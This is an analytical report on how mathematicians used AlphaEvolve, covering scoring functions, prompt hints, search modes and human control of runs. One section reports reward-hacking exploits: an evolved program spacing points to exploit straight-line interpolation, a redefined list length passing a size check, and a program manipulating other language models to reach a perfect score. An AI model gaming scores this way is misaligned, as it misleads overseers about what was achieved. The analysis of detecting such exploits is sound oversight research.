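A precise scoring function can be slow, which leaves time to test fewer candidates. The team faced this trade-off in a problem about the uncertainty principle, which limits how early a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. The scoring function estimated the last point at which a candidate changed sign, and an earlier point was better. Rounding errors could hide a very slight dip below zero much further out. The team wrote a fast version in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every number, and a slower version in rational arithmetic, which uses exact fractions. Georgiev and colleagues call the fast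 version "leaky" but do not describe a particular false result from it. Their best bound, 0.321591, was competitive with published ones but worse than the record of 0.3102. In related work on sphere packing, they had no real choice but to use extended precision and rational arithmetic.

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A program describes the sofa's movement by its position at a finite number of moments. If the scoring function checks only those moments, a sofa can pass even if it cuts through a wall between one moment and the next. The team instead counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. This rule prevents impossible sofas from being rewarded, though it may undervalue good ones. Using this rule, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best possible shape, known as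 Gerver's sofa, and found new designs for variants of the problem, including one in three dimensions.

### Exploits of faulty reasoning and code

In a problem about triangles in networks, AlphaEvolve exploited the scoring function in a way that more precise arithmetic would not have prevented. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can have if it contains a given fraction of all possible connections. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already found the exact answer for every fraction, so the problem tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover a known curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The scoring function plotted each one by its density of connections and its density of triangles, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area earned a better score.

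The scoring function's mistake was to join the points with straight lines. A network with half of all possible connections can be free of triangles, and one with two thirds of them can have a triangle density as low as 2/9, about 0.222. The line between these points passes through 0.111 at a connection density of 7/12, but the true curve bulges above it, and Razborov's theorem puts the minimum there at about 0.119. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, which made its area smaller than the area under the true curve.

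The team repaired the score using two facts that hold for every network of this kind. The minimum triangle density never falls as connections increase, and it never rises more than three times as fast as the connection density. From each point, the new scoring function drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area beneath these lines. In the example above, this gives 0.222 at a density of 7/12, which is well above the true minimum but is a safe estimate. Adding more points lowers it. After this change, AlphaEvolve's answers approached the correct curve.

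Other exploits target the code itself. The language model can write almost any program, including one that returns a type of data the scoring function does not expect. One user told Bäuerle and colleagues that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Such a list can pass a check on the number of items without containing that many. In the logic puzzle the team devised, evolved programs could question other language models, and one program reached a perfect score by manipulating those models.

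### How people noticed

The easiest exploits to notice were those that scored better than a theorem allows, because people already knew the limit. The team discovered its mistake in the triangle problem when AlphaEvolve produced an area below the proven minimum. In the first problem, people recognised the error because any ratio above 0.411 had to be false.

A surprising score can also mean the mathematicians were wrong. In a problem about the zeros of polynomials, the team believed it knew the exact boundary of a certain region and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The region turned out to be slightly larger. When the mathematicians looked at the polynomials AlphaEvolve had produced, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. They would have missed their mistake if they had assumed that every odd result was an exploit.

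Where no theorem could expose an error, the team sometimes measured the result again in another way. For a problem about arranging thin triangles to cover as little area as possible, it calculated areas with a geometry library and checked them against separate sampling estimates. In the flat-polynomials problem, the code estimated the polynomial's highest value on the unit circle by sampling a limited number of points. The highest sampled value cannot exceed the true maximum, so any error makes the polynomial look flatter than it is. After the runs, the team repeated the measurement with more points.

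An evolved program could be more than 1,000 lines long, so the outside mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues relied mostly on studying the constructions, pictures of them and the graph of scores over time. They often launched a short exploratory run, looked at where it was heading and restarted it with a changed set-up. Exploits were still common, and one participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

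An exploit that nobody noticed would probably look like a modest success on an unsolved problem. Most improvements in the project were small, so a slightly inflated score would not have stood out. In 11 dimensions, for instance, the proven upper limit for the kissing number is 868, so a false report of 593 spheres would not have contradicted any theorem. An exact check of the arrangement rules out such an error.

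Some of the reported results still lack an exact check. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. The goal is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found candidates with 198 points for degree 19 and 234 points for degree 21, which improved on the published records. The team accepted a candidate if its error was below 10⁻⁸, although a true design has an error of exactly zero. Georgiev and colleagues call these results high-precision candidates and leave the proof to future work. The candidates are probably right because the error is so small, but they are less certain than results that have been checked exactly.

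Even a correct score can mislead people about the question behind it. In a problem about sums and products of N numbers, the team wanted to know how a certain quantity grows as N gets large. AlphaEvolve's sets slightly beat the expected growth rate of N^(3/2) when N was around 30,000. After closer analysis, the mathematicians concluded that the test was too small and the advantage would disappear for large N. The relevant term depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of N, which is about 2.3 when N is 30,000 and does not reach 5 until N has more than 60 digits. No computer can test sets that large, so the scoring function could not have shown the difference.

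### What outsiders can check

Georgiev and colleagues published a repository with code for some of the experiments and many of the constructions. To check a construction, nobody has to trust AlphaEvolve or the team's scoring function. One of the problems compares the sums and differences of a finite set U of non-negative whole numbers that includes zero. Provided that the number of differences is no more than 2 max U + 1, the set proves that a certain constant is at least

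1 + log(number of differences / number of sums) / log(2 max U + 1).

The set U = {0, 1, 3} has seven differences, from −3 to 3, and six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so the formula gives 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. AlphaEvolve first found a set of 2,003 numbers that gives 1.1479, above the previous record of 1.14465, and later a set of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584. Anyone can repeat this count on both sets with a short program. Other researchers have since raised the bound to 1.173077 with methods closer to those used before AlphaEvolve.

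Outsiders have already worked with other results. Johann Schellhorn analysed and refined AlphaEvolve's packings of 11 and 12 hexagons and pointed out that, surprisingly, the final construction was not completely symmetric. Damek Davis worked on the convolution problem described at the start, where AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound to 1.5032. He tried a range of optimisation methods but could not improve on that bound.

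Failed searches are harder to check than successful ones because they produce no construction to examine. Schmeisser's conjecture concerns every point in the region spanned by a polynomial's zeros, but the scoring function tested only selected points on lines between the zeros. A polynomial that violated the conjecture only at other points could have received an unremarkable score, and the search might have dropped it. The team's report that it found no counterexample is therefore weaker evidence than a new construction, even if everyone involved was careful. Outsiders also can't learn from the repository how often the system exploited scoring functions, because Georgiev and colleagues give examples but no overall count.

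### What exploits mean for control

People decided how to measure success and could change the measure between runs, and the results depended heavily on this decision. The search treated a high score the same way whether it came from a discovery or an exploit, and AlphaEvolve was not asked to report flaws in a scoring function. People therefore had to notice a flaw themselves before they could correct it.

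In Drexler's terms, AlphaEvolve stayed within its bounded task. Its programs ran within their time limits, and no exploit that the team describes involved altering the scoring function or getting extra computing power. The problem was how people had described the goal. Bounding the task kept the consequences small, usually a few wasted hours, but did not ensure that the mathematicians got what they wanted.

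Even ordinary programming errors in a scoring function can weaken human control, because a search like AlphaEvolve's makes them matter more. A flaw that a person would rarely trigger by accident can raise a program's score, and AlphaEvolve then builds its next programs on that one. Optimisation software has always exploited badly written objectives, and the team fixed most of the errors quickly once it understood them. But a more capable language model will probably find more flaws, so people may have to write better scoring functions as the system improves. Such errors are easier to catch in mathematics, because a theorem sometimes shows that a score is impossible and exact checks can settle whether a construction is valid. Users of a service with a vaguer goal would have fewer ways to notice them.

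AI can take over some of the work of writing and checking scoring functions. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues tested, an assistant drafted the scoring function from a short description, and a second AI tool checked it for known kinds of exploit before the run began. Users could test the draft with little effort and revise it. The second tool caught many common flaws, but people still had to deal with new exploits that appeared during the runs.

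This arrangement made AlphaEvolve much easier to use for mathematicians who rarely program. One said they would never have got anywhere if they'd needed to write the code themselves. The arrangement also made these mathematicians more dependent on the assistant. One participant had only just learned that users could edit the experiment by hand. Another found that the assistant sometimes destroyed the rest of the scoring code when asked to update one function.

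## What the mathematicians told the system

The mathematicians could use the prompt to influence what the language model wrote before any program was scored. Georgiev and colleagues come closest to printing a whole prompt in the case of block stacking, a classic puzzle about how far a pile of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table without falling. They asked AlphaEvolve for a function that takes a whole number n and returns a list of numbers called "positions" with the highest possible score. They also supplied the 29-line scoring code, which returns −1 if the pile would topple and otherwise returns the position of the top block.

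Some prompts gave no advice about method. For the Thomson problem, which asks how N electrons on a sphere should spread out to minimise their energy, the team gave AlphaEvolve the energy formula. In the first hour, it matched the published values to within 10⁻⁸ for fewer than 50 electrons. Other prompts described the kind of program the team wanted. In generalizer mode, the team might ask for a short, fast, readable algorithm and explain that the score would be an average over small and large cases.

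A few prompts contained encouragement. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine, without giving figures, that phrases such as "You can do this" seemed to help and that the team doesn't know why.

Preparing a problem mostly meant writing the prompt and the scoring function, which took up to a few hours on average. At three hours each, 67 problems would take one person about 200 hours, or five working weeks. The mathematicians could leave the optimisation method to AlphaEvolve, and they expect that setting up a traditional approach from scratch would usually take much longer, though they did not time one for comparison. The average also doesn't measure the total attention a problem needed, because the team sometimes studied the results and started again with new advice.

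### Runs with and without advice

One very short hint, about Nikodym sets in the plane, had a large effect. A finite field is a number system with q elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The plane over this field consists of the q² points whose two coordinates come from it. A set of these points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to find a Nikodym set that leaves out as many points as possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points, and had proved that no Nikodym set can leave out more than q^(3/2) + 1.

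Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets of size q² − O(q log q), which means that the number of missing points was at most some constant times q log q. The team then ran the same experiment again and added one fact, that a set of size

q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q)

was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets with c·q^(3/2) points missing, for a small constant c, and eventually found several different sets of the size named in the hint.

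For q = 101² = 10,201, the plane has 104,060,401 points. If we take the unknown constant as 1 and ignore lower-order terms, the unaided sets leave out about 94,000 points and the later ones about 1,030,000, or 11 times as many. The later sets still contain 99% of the plane, but the gap between the two results widens as q grows.

The hint gave a target size but no method. Georgiev and colleagues call its effect curious and do not explain it. The number may have helped the language model recall the published construction, or it may have led the model to abandon ideas that could never reach the target. Nobody could confidently give such a hint on an unsolved problem, because the possible sizes are unknown. In another experiment, the team gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper containing a complicated construction and asked it to reproduce the construction in code. AlphaEvolve did so in a few hundred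 iterations and added small tricks that slightly improved the result for small primes.

On difference bases, the problem that came from the AI literature search, AlphaEvolve could not beat the published ratio of 2.6571 by itself. It reached 2.6390 after the team showed it correct code for generating Singer difference sets. This closed about 8% of the gap between the old record and the proven lower limit of 2.434. A Singer set is a set of whole numbers modulo m in which every non-zero remainder occurs exactly once as a difference. In the set {0, 1, 3, 9} modulo 13, for example, the ordinary differences are 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9, and the other remainders appear only by wrapping around, as when 0 − 9 becomes 4. Differences in a difference basis may not wrap around, so AlphaEvolve still had to build a solution from the Singer sets.

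The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is a good test of advice because mathematicians know the exact value of its constant C, but the language model did not seem to connect the scoring formula with the literature. In the team's version, one chooses positions y₁ < … < yₙ on a line and positive numbers k₁, …, kₙ. For each i ≤ j, let K = kᵢ + … + kⱼ and mark the interval from yⱼ − K to yᵢ + K if it isn't empty. The total length marked, divided by twice the sum of all the k's, is a lower bound for C.

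Suppose every k is 1 and the positions are 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 3n. The intervals around single positions cover a length of 2n, and the intervals for neighbouring pairs fill the n − 1 gaps of length 1 between them. This gives

C ≥ (3n − 1)/(2n) = 3/2 − 1/(2n),

which approaches 3/2 as n grows. In generalizer mode AlphaEvolve found this argument quickly and then made no further progress. Mathematicians had once conjectured that 3/2 was the true value, until one of them, Aldaz, found a better example. When the team gave more hints, including some related to Aldaz's construction, AlphaEvolve reached about 1.533. The true value is (11 + √61)/12, or about 1.5675, so the advice closed roughly half of the remaining gap. Georgiev and colleagues describe the new sequences as essentially variations of the hints.

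In the Kakeya needle problem, whether AlphaEvolve needed advice depended on the mode. The task is to slide n thin triangles, each leaning at a slightly different angle, along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. The mathematician Uri Keich had given a rule that works when n is a power of 2 and uses the binary digits of each triangle's number to decide how far to move it. In search mode, with n fixed and no hints, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement that covered less area than Keich's within 5 to 10 evolution steps, or one to two hours.

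Finding a rule for every n took several rounds of advice. AlphaEvolve first spaced the triangles evenly and adjusted them slightly, which did worse than Keich's rule, especially for large n. The mathematicians added hints to avoid such arrangements, and AlphaEvolve switched to other ideas, such as geometric progressions, which also fell short for large n. They then suggested Keich's construction as a starting point, a hint that only someone who knew the literature could give. AlphaEvolve extended the construction to values of n that are not powers of 2. The mathematicians noticed that the new rule performed badly just above each power of 2, where it put one triangle far from the rest. They asked for a correction and got a better rule.

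Advice can also limit what the system finds. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, about long sequences of +1s and −1s, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 without guidance before its progress slowed. The team then advised it to try sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so. In a multiplicative sequence, the entry at position mn is the product of the entries at m and n whenever m and n have no common factor. With this hint, AlphaEvolve reached 380 in the same amount of time. The longest valid sequence that is exactly multiplicative has only 344 entries, so AlphaEvolve must have departed from the exact rule. But the longest valid sequence of any kind has 1,160 entries, and the hint may have kept the search near the multiplicative sequences, which do not include it.

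Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve always tries to get the most out of advice while keeping its gist. Their experiment on splitting N! into N large factors fits that description less well. They compared runs with no hints, runs that could call an existing program by Andrew Sutherland, and runs that could also rewrite that program. For large N, the program helped, but permission to rewrite it made little difference. With or without that permission, AlphaEvolve used the program only once, to get a starting point. For 200!, it raised the smallest factor from Sutherland's 56 to 59, the best possible value.

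The paper does not report how often these comparisons were repeated. The search is partly random, so one lucky run could explain a small difference, but is unlikely to explain the one in the Nikodym experiment. The team had also usually seen an unaided run before writing the hint, and could have learned from that run.

AlphaEvolve did well on other problems without any advice. One is about how the number of sums compares with the number of differences in a set of whole numbers, and AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on an exponent from 1.0598 to 1.1219. Another is to find the highest possible probability that three random numbers add up to less than twice a fourth, if all four come from the same distribution. The best lower bound had been 0.367 for about six months. AlphaEvolve found 0.389 within a few hours, and mathematicians later proved a higher bound of 0.4007.

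### What the team held back

Sometimes the mathematicians told AlphaEvolve less than they could have. Their experiment with the prime number theorem was nearly blind. The theorem says that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/log x, approaches 1. An older method proves weaker lower bounds on this ratio. One gives weights ν(n) to finitely many whole numbers so that the sum of ν(n)/n is zero, then finds a positive λ that the sum of ν(n)⌊x/n⌋ never exceeds for any x ≥ 1, where ⌊x/n⌋ is x/n rounded down. The lower bound is

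−(1/λ) Σ ν(n) (log n)/n.

For example, weights of 1 on the numbers 1 and 30, and −1 on 2, 3 and 5, allow λ = 1 and give about 0.921.

Without mentioning primes, the team asked AlphaEvolve for part of a function that would score well under a hidden evaluation having "something to do with number theory", and told it to study its best previous function and guess the general form. AlphaEvolve identified the Möbius function as important. This function is 1 for products of an even number of distinct primes, −1 for products of an odd number, and 0 for all other numbers. Good weights resemble a shortened version of it. AlphaEvolve's final score was 0.938, below the bound of 0.9926 that James Joseph Sylvester obtained in the nineteenth century, which the same method can prove.

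AlphaEvolve reached this result without being told what the problem was. Georgiev and colleagues report no matching run with a full description, so it is unclear how much withholding that description hurt the result. Tao has said that AlphaEvolve struggled with the number-theoretic structure of such problems even with suitable expert hints, so a fuller prompt might not have helped much.

The team had a different reason to hide information when the language model already knew the answer, since the run would then test memory more than search. In the Hausdorff–Young inequality, for example, the best function is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The team varied how much context it gave, but AlphaEvolve guessed the Gaussian at once or within two iterations every time.

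Block stacking was an attempt to avoid this. Neither the task nor the scoring code mentioned blocks or a table. The greatest overhang is

½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

block widths, which comes to 25/24 for four blocks. AlphaEvolve found the correct form after one or two iterations, and the language model's notes show it working from the inequalities in the scoring code towards a rule for each position. At the next iteration it rewrote the rule using the sum in the formula. The notes suggest that it derived the answer, but the formula is famous and the disguise was thin.

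A paper left out of the prompt may still have been in the model's training data. For Kakeya sets in four dimensions, the team did not give AlphaEvolve the paper that contains the best known construction. AlphaEvolve still produced a set that matched this construction outside a three-dimensional part of the space, apart from trivial changes of variable. We can't determine from the output whether the model learned the idea from the paper in training or found it independently.

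The mathematicians also withheld data to get more general programs. On problems such as block stacking and Kakeya sets, they showed AlphaEvolve its previous best solutions only for small cases. They found that the resulting programs worked better across a wide range of sizes, and they suspect that having less data encouraged more fundamental ideas. Users who want a rule that works everywhere may do better by giving AlphaEvolve fewer examples, even if they have plenty.

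### Experts and non-experts

Georgiev and colleagues claim that AlphaEvolve always did much better with a subject expert, but they give no figures and do not say whom they compared, on which problems or how many times. The claim rests on the impressions of people who worked with the system for months, which deserve some weight, but "always" could refer to a handful of cases. Georgiev and colleagues also say that a single insightful piece of expert advice almost always led to significantly better results, and the comparisons above support this.

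If experts do get better results, their prompts may be only part of the reason. An expert may also write a better scoring function or notice sooner that a run has gone wrong. Whoever tries a problem second can learn from the first attempt, and the authors say their own prompting improved with practice.

A controlled test could recruit, say, 20 specialists in packing problems and 20 in additive combinatorics, give them all the same training on AlphaEvolve, and assign each person one problem from each field. Each person would work once as an expert and once as a non-expert, so differences in skill with the tool would not be mistaken for differences in subject knowledge. Half would start with their own field. All 40 would use the same language model, scoring functions and computing budget, and would run each prompt several times. The problems would be ones whose answers the model is unlikely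 to have seen. A second round in which people wrote their own scoring functions would show how much of the experts' advantage comes from writing those functions.

"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" says in its introduction that AlphaEvolve can take on large classes of problems "without requiring extensive expert supervision for each new problem". Gómez-Serrano also made expertise sound less important when he told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues matched in a day or two what specialists might achieve in months.

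These statements are compatible. Gómez-Serrano compares a non-expert who has AlphaEvolve with an expert who does not, while the claim about subject experts is about two people who both have it. A non-expert could match a specialist's months of work in two days, and the specialist could do better still with the same tool. The remark about supervision concerns how much attention a problem needs, and the Nikodym hint shows that a very small amount can decide the outcome.

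Also, "non-expert" here refers only to professional mathematicians, one of them a Fields Medalist, working outside their own specialities. Singer's, Keich's and Aldaz's constructions were in the published literature, which such people know how to search. The project provides very little evidence of what someone without mathematical training could have done.

The claim about supervision seems too strong for generalizer mode. AlphaEvolve needed hints on Nikodym sets, the Hardy–Littlewood inequality and the Kakeya needle problem when the team wanted a construction that worked for many sizes. It needed less help to find a single good object, although difference bases are a clear exception.

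### How many words of steering

In November 2025 a reader who was collecting examples of AI assistance in research mathematics asked Tao how many words the team had provided across the 67 problems, or for any one of them. The reader wanted to know how many bits of human steering each result required and to track that number over time. If it fell steadily while the results stayed equally good, that would be evidence that people were handing over more of the work.

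The team's repository includes prompts, so anyone can count the words in them for an experiment published there. But it covers only some of the experiments, so the words can't be totaled for all 67 problems. Counting only final prompts would also leave out earlier versions that the team abandoned, which were part of the steering too. In the Kakeya needle problem, for example, it would miss the rounds of advice that failed.

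Word count is a poor measure of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a mathematician picks one of eight equally plausible target sizes for a Nikodym set, the hint carries three bits, whether it takes five words or fifty. A published paper may add thousands of words to a prompt, though the user wrote none of them. Telling AlphaEvolve to try a Gaussian for the Hausdorff–Young inequality would add almost no information, since the language model proposes it anyway. The scoring function is also hard to measure in words because it is code, though it steers the search throughout a run.

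A better way to measure the effect of a piece of advice would be to remove it, run the experiment again and see how much worse the result is. The Erdős discrepancy experiment comes close to this: it reached a length of 200 without advice and 380 with it, in the same time. Researchers could also measure how much longer an unaided run takes to catch up, if it ever does. On problems as cheap to run as the convolution one, they could repeat this many times.

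Newer ways of using AlphaEvolve make word counts still harder to interpret. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, a guide to the cloud version, offers "skills" that let a coding assistant help with an experiment from start to finish, so a person can type less and leave the assistant to fill in the details. The number of human words would fall whether the assistant had taken over some of the decisions or the person still made them all and had only stopped writing them out.

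## What the system decided during the search

Once the prompt and the scoring function were ready, the mathematicians started a run and AlphaEvolve wrote the code. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), by mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, uses the term "evolve block" for the code that the language model may rewrite.

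Inside that block the model could write a formula, a random search or a call to a standard optimisation library. One benchmark in the 2025 project was Young's inequality, where the best answer is a pair of bell curves whose widths have a certain ratio. AlphaEvolve consistently began with two standard bell curves, then made their heights and widths adjustable, then added a loop to tune them. The loop usually used gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number slightly in the direction that improves the score. The team had kept its instructions as short as possible, so the tuning loop was probably the system's own addition.

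AlphaEvolve could also improve on a method that people had written. In the search for a network with no closed circuit of length 4, 8, 16 and so on, the team's scoring code first deleted surplus connections by a simple rule. AlphaEvolve's programs began deleting them too, in orders that Georgiev and colleagues say worked much better.

The team also let AlphaEvolve choose some numerical settings, such as how finely to divide a function when estimating an integral. In *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the project, Tao (2025) wrote that this was sometimes better than working out the settings in advance, although a little theory beforehand helped.

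### Search mode

A call to a language model is slow, but in search mode each call leads to a large amount of fast computation. If a search routine has 100 seconds and checking one candidate takes a ten-thousandth of a second, it can try a million candidates. The routine's score is that of the best candidate it finds.

Each routine starts from the best construction found so far and tries to improve it. Routines that make large changes tend to do well early in a run, but near the end large changes usually spoil a good construction, so routines that make small adjustments score better. Georgiev and colleagues say that the final result often comes from a sequence of specialised routines. Nobody planned the sequence, and the last routine might not be able to produce that result by itself.

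The search is hard to follow. In the Tammes problem, which asks for N points on a sphere that are as far apart as possible, the evolved programs often handled a few small values of N separately and ran an optimiser for the rest. With more search time, the optimisers could become long and obscure. The team had some influence over how readable the programs were, because it could ask for shorter code or reduce the search time.

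The mathematicians developed search mode after trying to control the search method themselves. In their first problem, each model call produced a single function, and the calls were the bottleneck. To get more out of each call, they wrote code that applied a fixed set of simple transformations to the function and scored thousands of variants. They later concluded that forcing their own search method on AlphaEvolve had restricted it.

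Search mode did better on the four related problems, but the team also changed which functions it allowed, which may explain some of the difference. The first problem did have room for improvement, since *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026) gives an explicit function, with a proof, that beats the bound the team had failed to improve.

Another problem gives better evidence that freedom to invent search methods helped. The task is to choose as many points as possible from an n × n × n grid with no five on a common sphere or plane. Wagner and three co-authors had earlier found 22 points for n = 8 and 27 for n = 10, using code optimised for graphics processors. AlphaEvolve found 23 and 28 on much slower ordinary processors. Georgiev and colleagues say it did better because it tried thousands of unusual local search methods until one happened to work.

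### Two convolution problems

In the convolution problem from the start of this report, a lower ratio is better. Each candidate f was a step function, with a constant height on each of n equal parts of the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. A flat function has a ratio of 2. Two steps with heights 1 and 1/2 lower it to 16/9, or about 1.778, and ten steps are enough to get below π/2.

The previous record of 1.50992 came from a Newton-type method, which picks a promising direction for changing all the heights at once and then moves the best distance in that direction. The mathematicians described this general method to AlphaEvolve, which wrote its own version using "cubic backtracking". This shortens a step that went too far, using a cubic curve to estimate the right length. AlphaEvolve's successive functions scored 1.5053, 1.5040 and 1.5032, the last of which set the new record.

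Other AI systems have since lowered the bound a little further. According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), a system called ThetaEvolve refined AlphaEvolve's function and reached 1.50314. The paper's own system, TTT-Discover, keeps training its language model while it works on a problem. It reached 1.50286 with 30,000 steps, which appears to be the current record.

The other problem asks how closely f ∗ f, the convolution of a non-negative function with itself, can resemble a flat block. The measure is

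∫ (f ∗ f)² dt, divided by (highest value of f ∗ f) × ∫ (f ∗ f) dt.

The score cannot exceed 1, and it would equal 1 if f ∗ f were a perfectly flat block. If f equals 1 between 0 and 1 and is zero elsewhere, f ∗ f is a triangle of height 1 and width 2. The area under it is 1 and the area under its square is 2/3, so the score is 2/3. The best published function scored 0.88922.

In a quick experiment, AlphaEvolve found a 50-step function that scored 0.8962. *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality* (Boyer and Li, 2025) then presented a 575-step function that scored 0.901564. Boyer and Li had found it by gradient-based methods in November 2024, before they knew of AlphaEvolve's result. After seeing this function, the DeepMind team ran its own experiment for longer. Within a few hours, AlphaEvolve's programs also began to use gradient-based methods, and several hours later, with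 some extra heuristics, they found a 50,000-step function that scored 0.961.

Georgiev and colleagues do not mention giving AlphaEvolve a hint about gradients, so it probably changed methods without one. But it had time to do so only because they decided to continue after the quick experiment, and they continued because two other mathematicians had beaten them. If they had stopped, AlphaEvolve would have seemed worse than a standard technique.

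The team correctly expected that more steps would raise the score further. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) started from AlphaEvolve's function, refined it with up to 1.6 million steps and reached 0.96258. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 0.9626 from EinsteinArena, where AI agents build on one another's submissions. The two scores are the same when rounded to four decimal places, so it is unclear which is higher. TTT-Discover, the record holder on the other problem, reached only 0.959 on this one.

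| Score | Steps | Source of the function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88922 | 20 | Máté Matolcsi and Carlos Vinuesa |
| 0.8962 | 50 | AlphaEvolve, quick experiment |
| 0.901564 | 575 | Boyer and Li |
| 0.961 | 50,000 | AlphaEvolve, longer run |
| 0.96258 | up to 1.6 million | *ImprovEvolve* |

### Generalizer mode

In generalizer mode, where one program has to work for many problem sizes, AlphaEvolve can solve the small cases by brute force. The model receives some of those solutions as input and proposes a rule that might extend to the large cases.

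Block stacking shows how this can produce a formula. A pile is stable if, at every level, the centre of gravity of the blocks above lies over the block or table below. The plan in the language model's notes was to push each of these conditions to its limit. With four blocks, this puts the second block half a width behind the top one. Each lower block is half a width further back than the average position of all those above it, so the third is 3/4 of a width behind the top one and the fourth is 11/12. The same rule puts the edge of the table 25/24 of a width behind the top block's outer end.

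AlphaEvolve's first correct program repeated this averaging in a loop. The distances between successive levels are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8, which add up to the overhang in the formula given earlier. The program also moved the pile back very slightly, because the scoring code rejected a pile that was exactly at its tipping point.

The sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was harder. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlapping, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. For an n × n grid, an easy arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles. The best possible number is

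n + 2√n − 3,

rounded up to a whole number. For n = 9 the easy arrangement needs 16 tiles and the best needs 12. For n = 2025 the numbers are 4,048 and 2,112.

The team asked for a program that would tile a grid of any size. The score was the number of tiles plus a penalty for each row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares, and overlapping tiles made the penalty infinite. For each new program, the language model was given the best earlier programs and the previous program's tilings of several small grids, often with encouragement to extend the pattern in those tilings. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for every grid whose side length is a perfect square, including 2025 = 45². Tao wrote that no frontier model could do this at the time. AlphaEvolve did not attempt to prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles, which is the harder half of the Olympiad problem.

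The prompt asked for a program for all n, but the team tested the programs only on perfect squares. The best arrangement for perfect squares differs slightly from the best one for all n, and AlphaEvolve's results for other sizes were uneven. Some of its programs generated the right tilings directly, while others, according to Georgiev and colleagues, produced working tilings by chance, without identifying the mathematical reason they worked.

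In the tiling problem, as in block stacking, the team showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n. This probably helped because a model that sees many large solutions can copy their details or add special cases, while one that sees only a few small solutions has little to use except the pattern.

Generalizer mode does not always lead to a formula. For the Thomson problem, which is about arranging electrons on a sphere, the team tested programs on 21 different numbers of electrons between 4 and 500. Most of the programs placed the electrons by a rough rule and then improved the positions numerically. The programs ran reasonably fast, but it is difficult to work out from them how the energy behaves as the number of electrons grows.

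### Threads, models and stopping

People set the limits within which AlphaEvolve made these choices. The time limit for each program also largely determined how much computing a run used. For example, a run with 1,000 model calls and 100 seconds of testing per program uses about 28 hours of processor time if each test occupies one processor.

In its tests of parallel computing on the first convolution problem, the team averaged the results of 100 experiments with two threads, 40 with five, 20 with ten and 10 with twenty. Runs with more threads were faster but cost more, because each thread makes its own calls to the language model, so doubling the threads roughly doubles the rate of calls. Georgiev and colleagues call the results noisy.

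On the same problem, the cheap language model beat the old record for less money than the expensive one. It needed about twice as many calls, and that gap tended to widen on harder problems. The team also saw runs that used only expensive models do worse than runs that occasionally included a cheap one. Its explanation is that a weaker model usually produces worse ideas, but they add variety to the search.

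AlphaEvolve did not choose its own thread count or mix of models, and people decided when to end a run, sometimes before the results had stopped improving. The team stopped the two-dimensional sofa experiments when the areas were within 0.02% and 1.5% of the best known values. In another problem, finding the largest polyhedron with a given number of corners on a sphere, AlphaEvolve matched roughly the first 60 published results, and the team did not try the remaining 70 or so. Some of the project's failures and near misses therefore partly reflect how long people were willing to wait.

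Georgiev and colleagues say it would be a significant step towards greater autonomy to let AlphaEvolve choose its own hyperparameters, the settings that control how a search runs, so that it could adapt its strategy as it goes. AlphaEvolve already chose some of the numerical settings within a problem. If it also controlled the number of calls and the length of a run, it would be deciding how much money to spend. People could still set a maximum, but they would have fewer occasions to look at a run and decide whether it is worth continuing.

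### When the method shaped the answer

Most of AlphaEvolve's decisions were about which methods to use. It could not change the scoring function, and a record is equally valid whichever method found it. But different methods can lead to different mathematical objects, and people learn different things from them.

People still chose which mode to use, and on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality that choice affected both the number they got and whether they could explain it. The true constant is about 1.5675. In search mode, AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 by randomly altering sequences of numbers on a large scale, which gave no explanation. In generalizer mode without hints, it reached only 3/2, but it did so with a simple pattern that a person can check for every n. A team that saw only this second result might have taken 3/2 for the true value, as mathematicians once did.

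AlphaEvolve made the important choice in the problem about sums and products. The task is to choose about √p numbers modulo a prime p that produce few different sums and few different products. The usual construction takes the numbers that belong to both an arithmetic and a geometric progression. AlphaEvolve found sets of this kind, but it also built sets from Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. It kept those for which a² + b² was below a limit and had only small prime factors, typically no larger than 13 or 17, and then converted them to numbers modulo p.

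These sets seemed to beat the expected growth rate until the mathematicians looked more closely. They used Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, to find out what the program was doing. Part of the apparent advantage came from the Gaussian integers having four units (1, −1, i and −i), where the ordinary integers have two. If AlphaEvolve had stayed with progressions, there might have been no apparent improvement to explain. As far as the published account shows, the mathematicians had not asked for Gaussian integers, but AlphaEvolve's choice to use them produced a mathematical claim that people had to assess.

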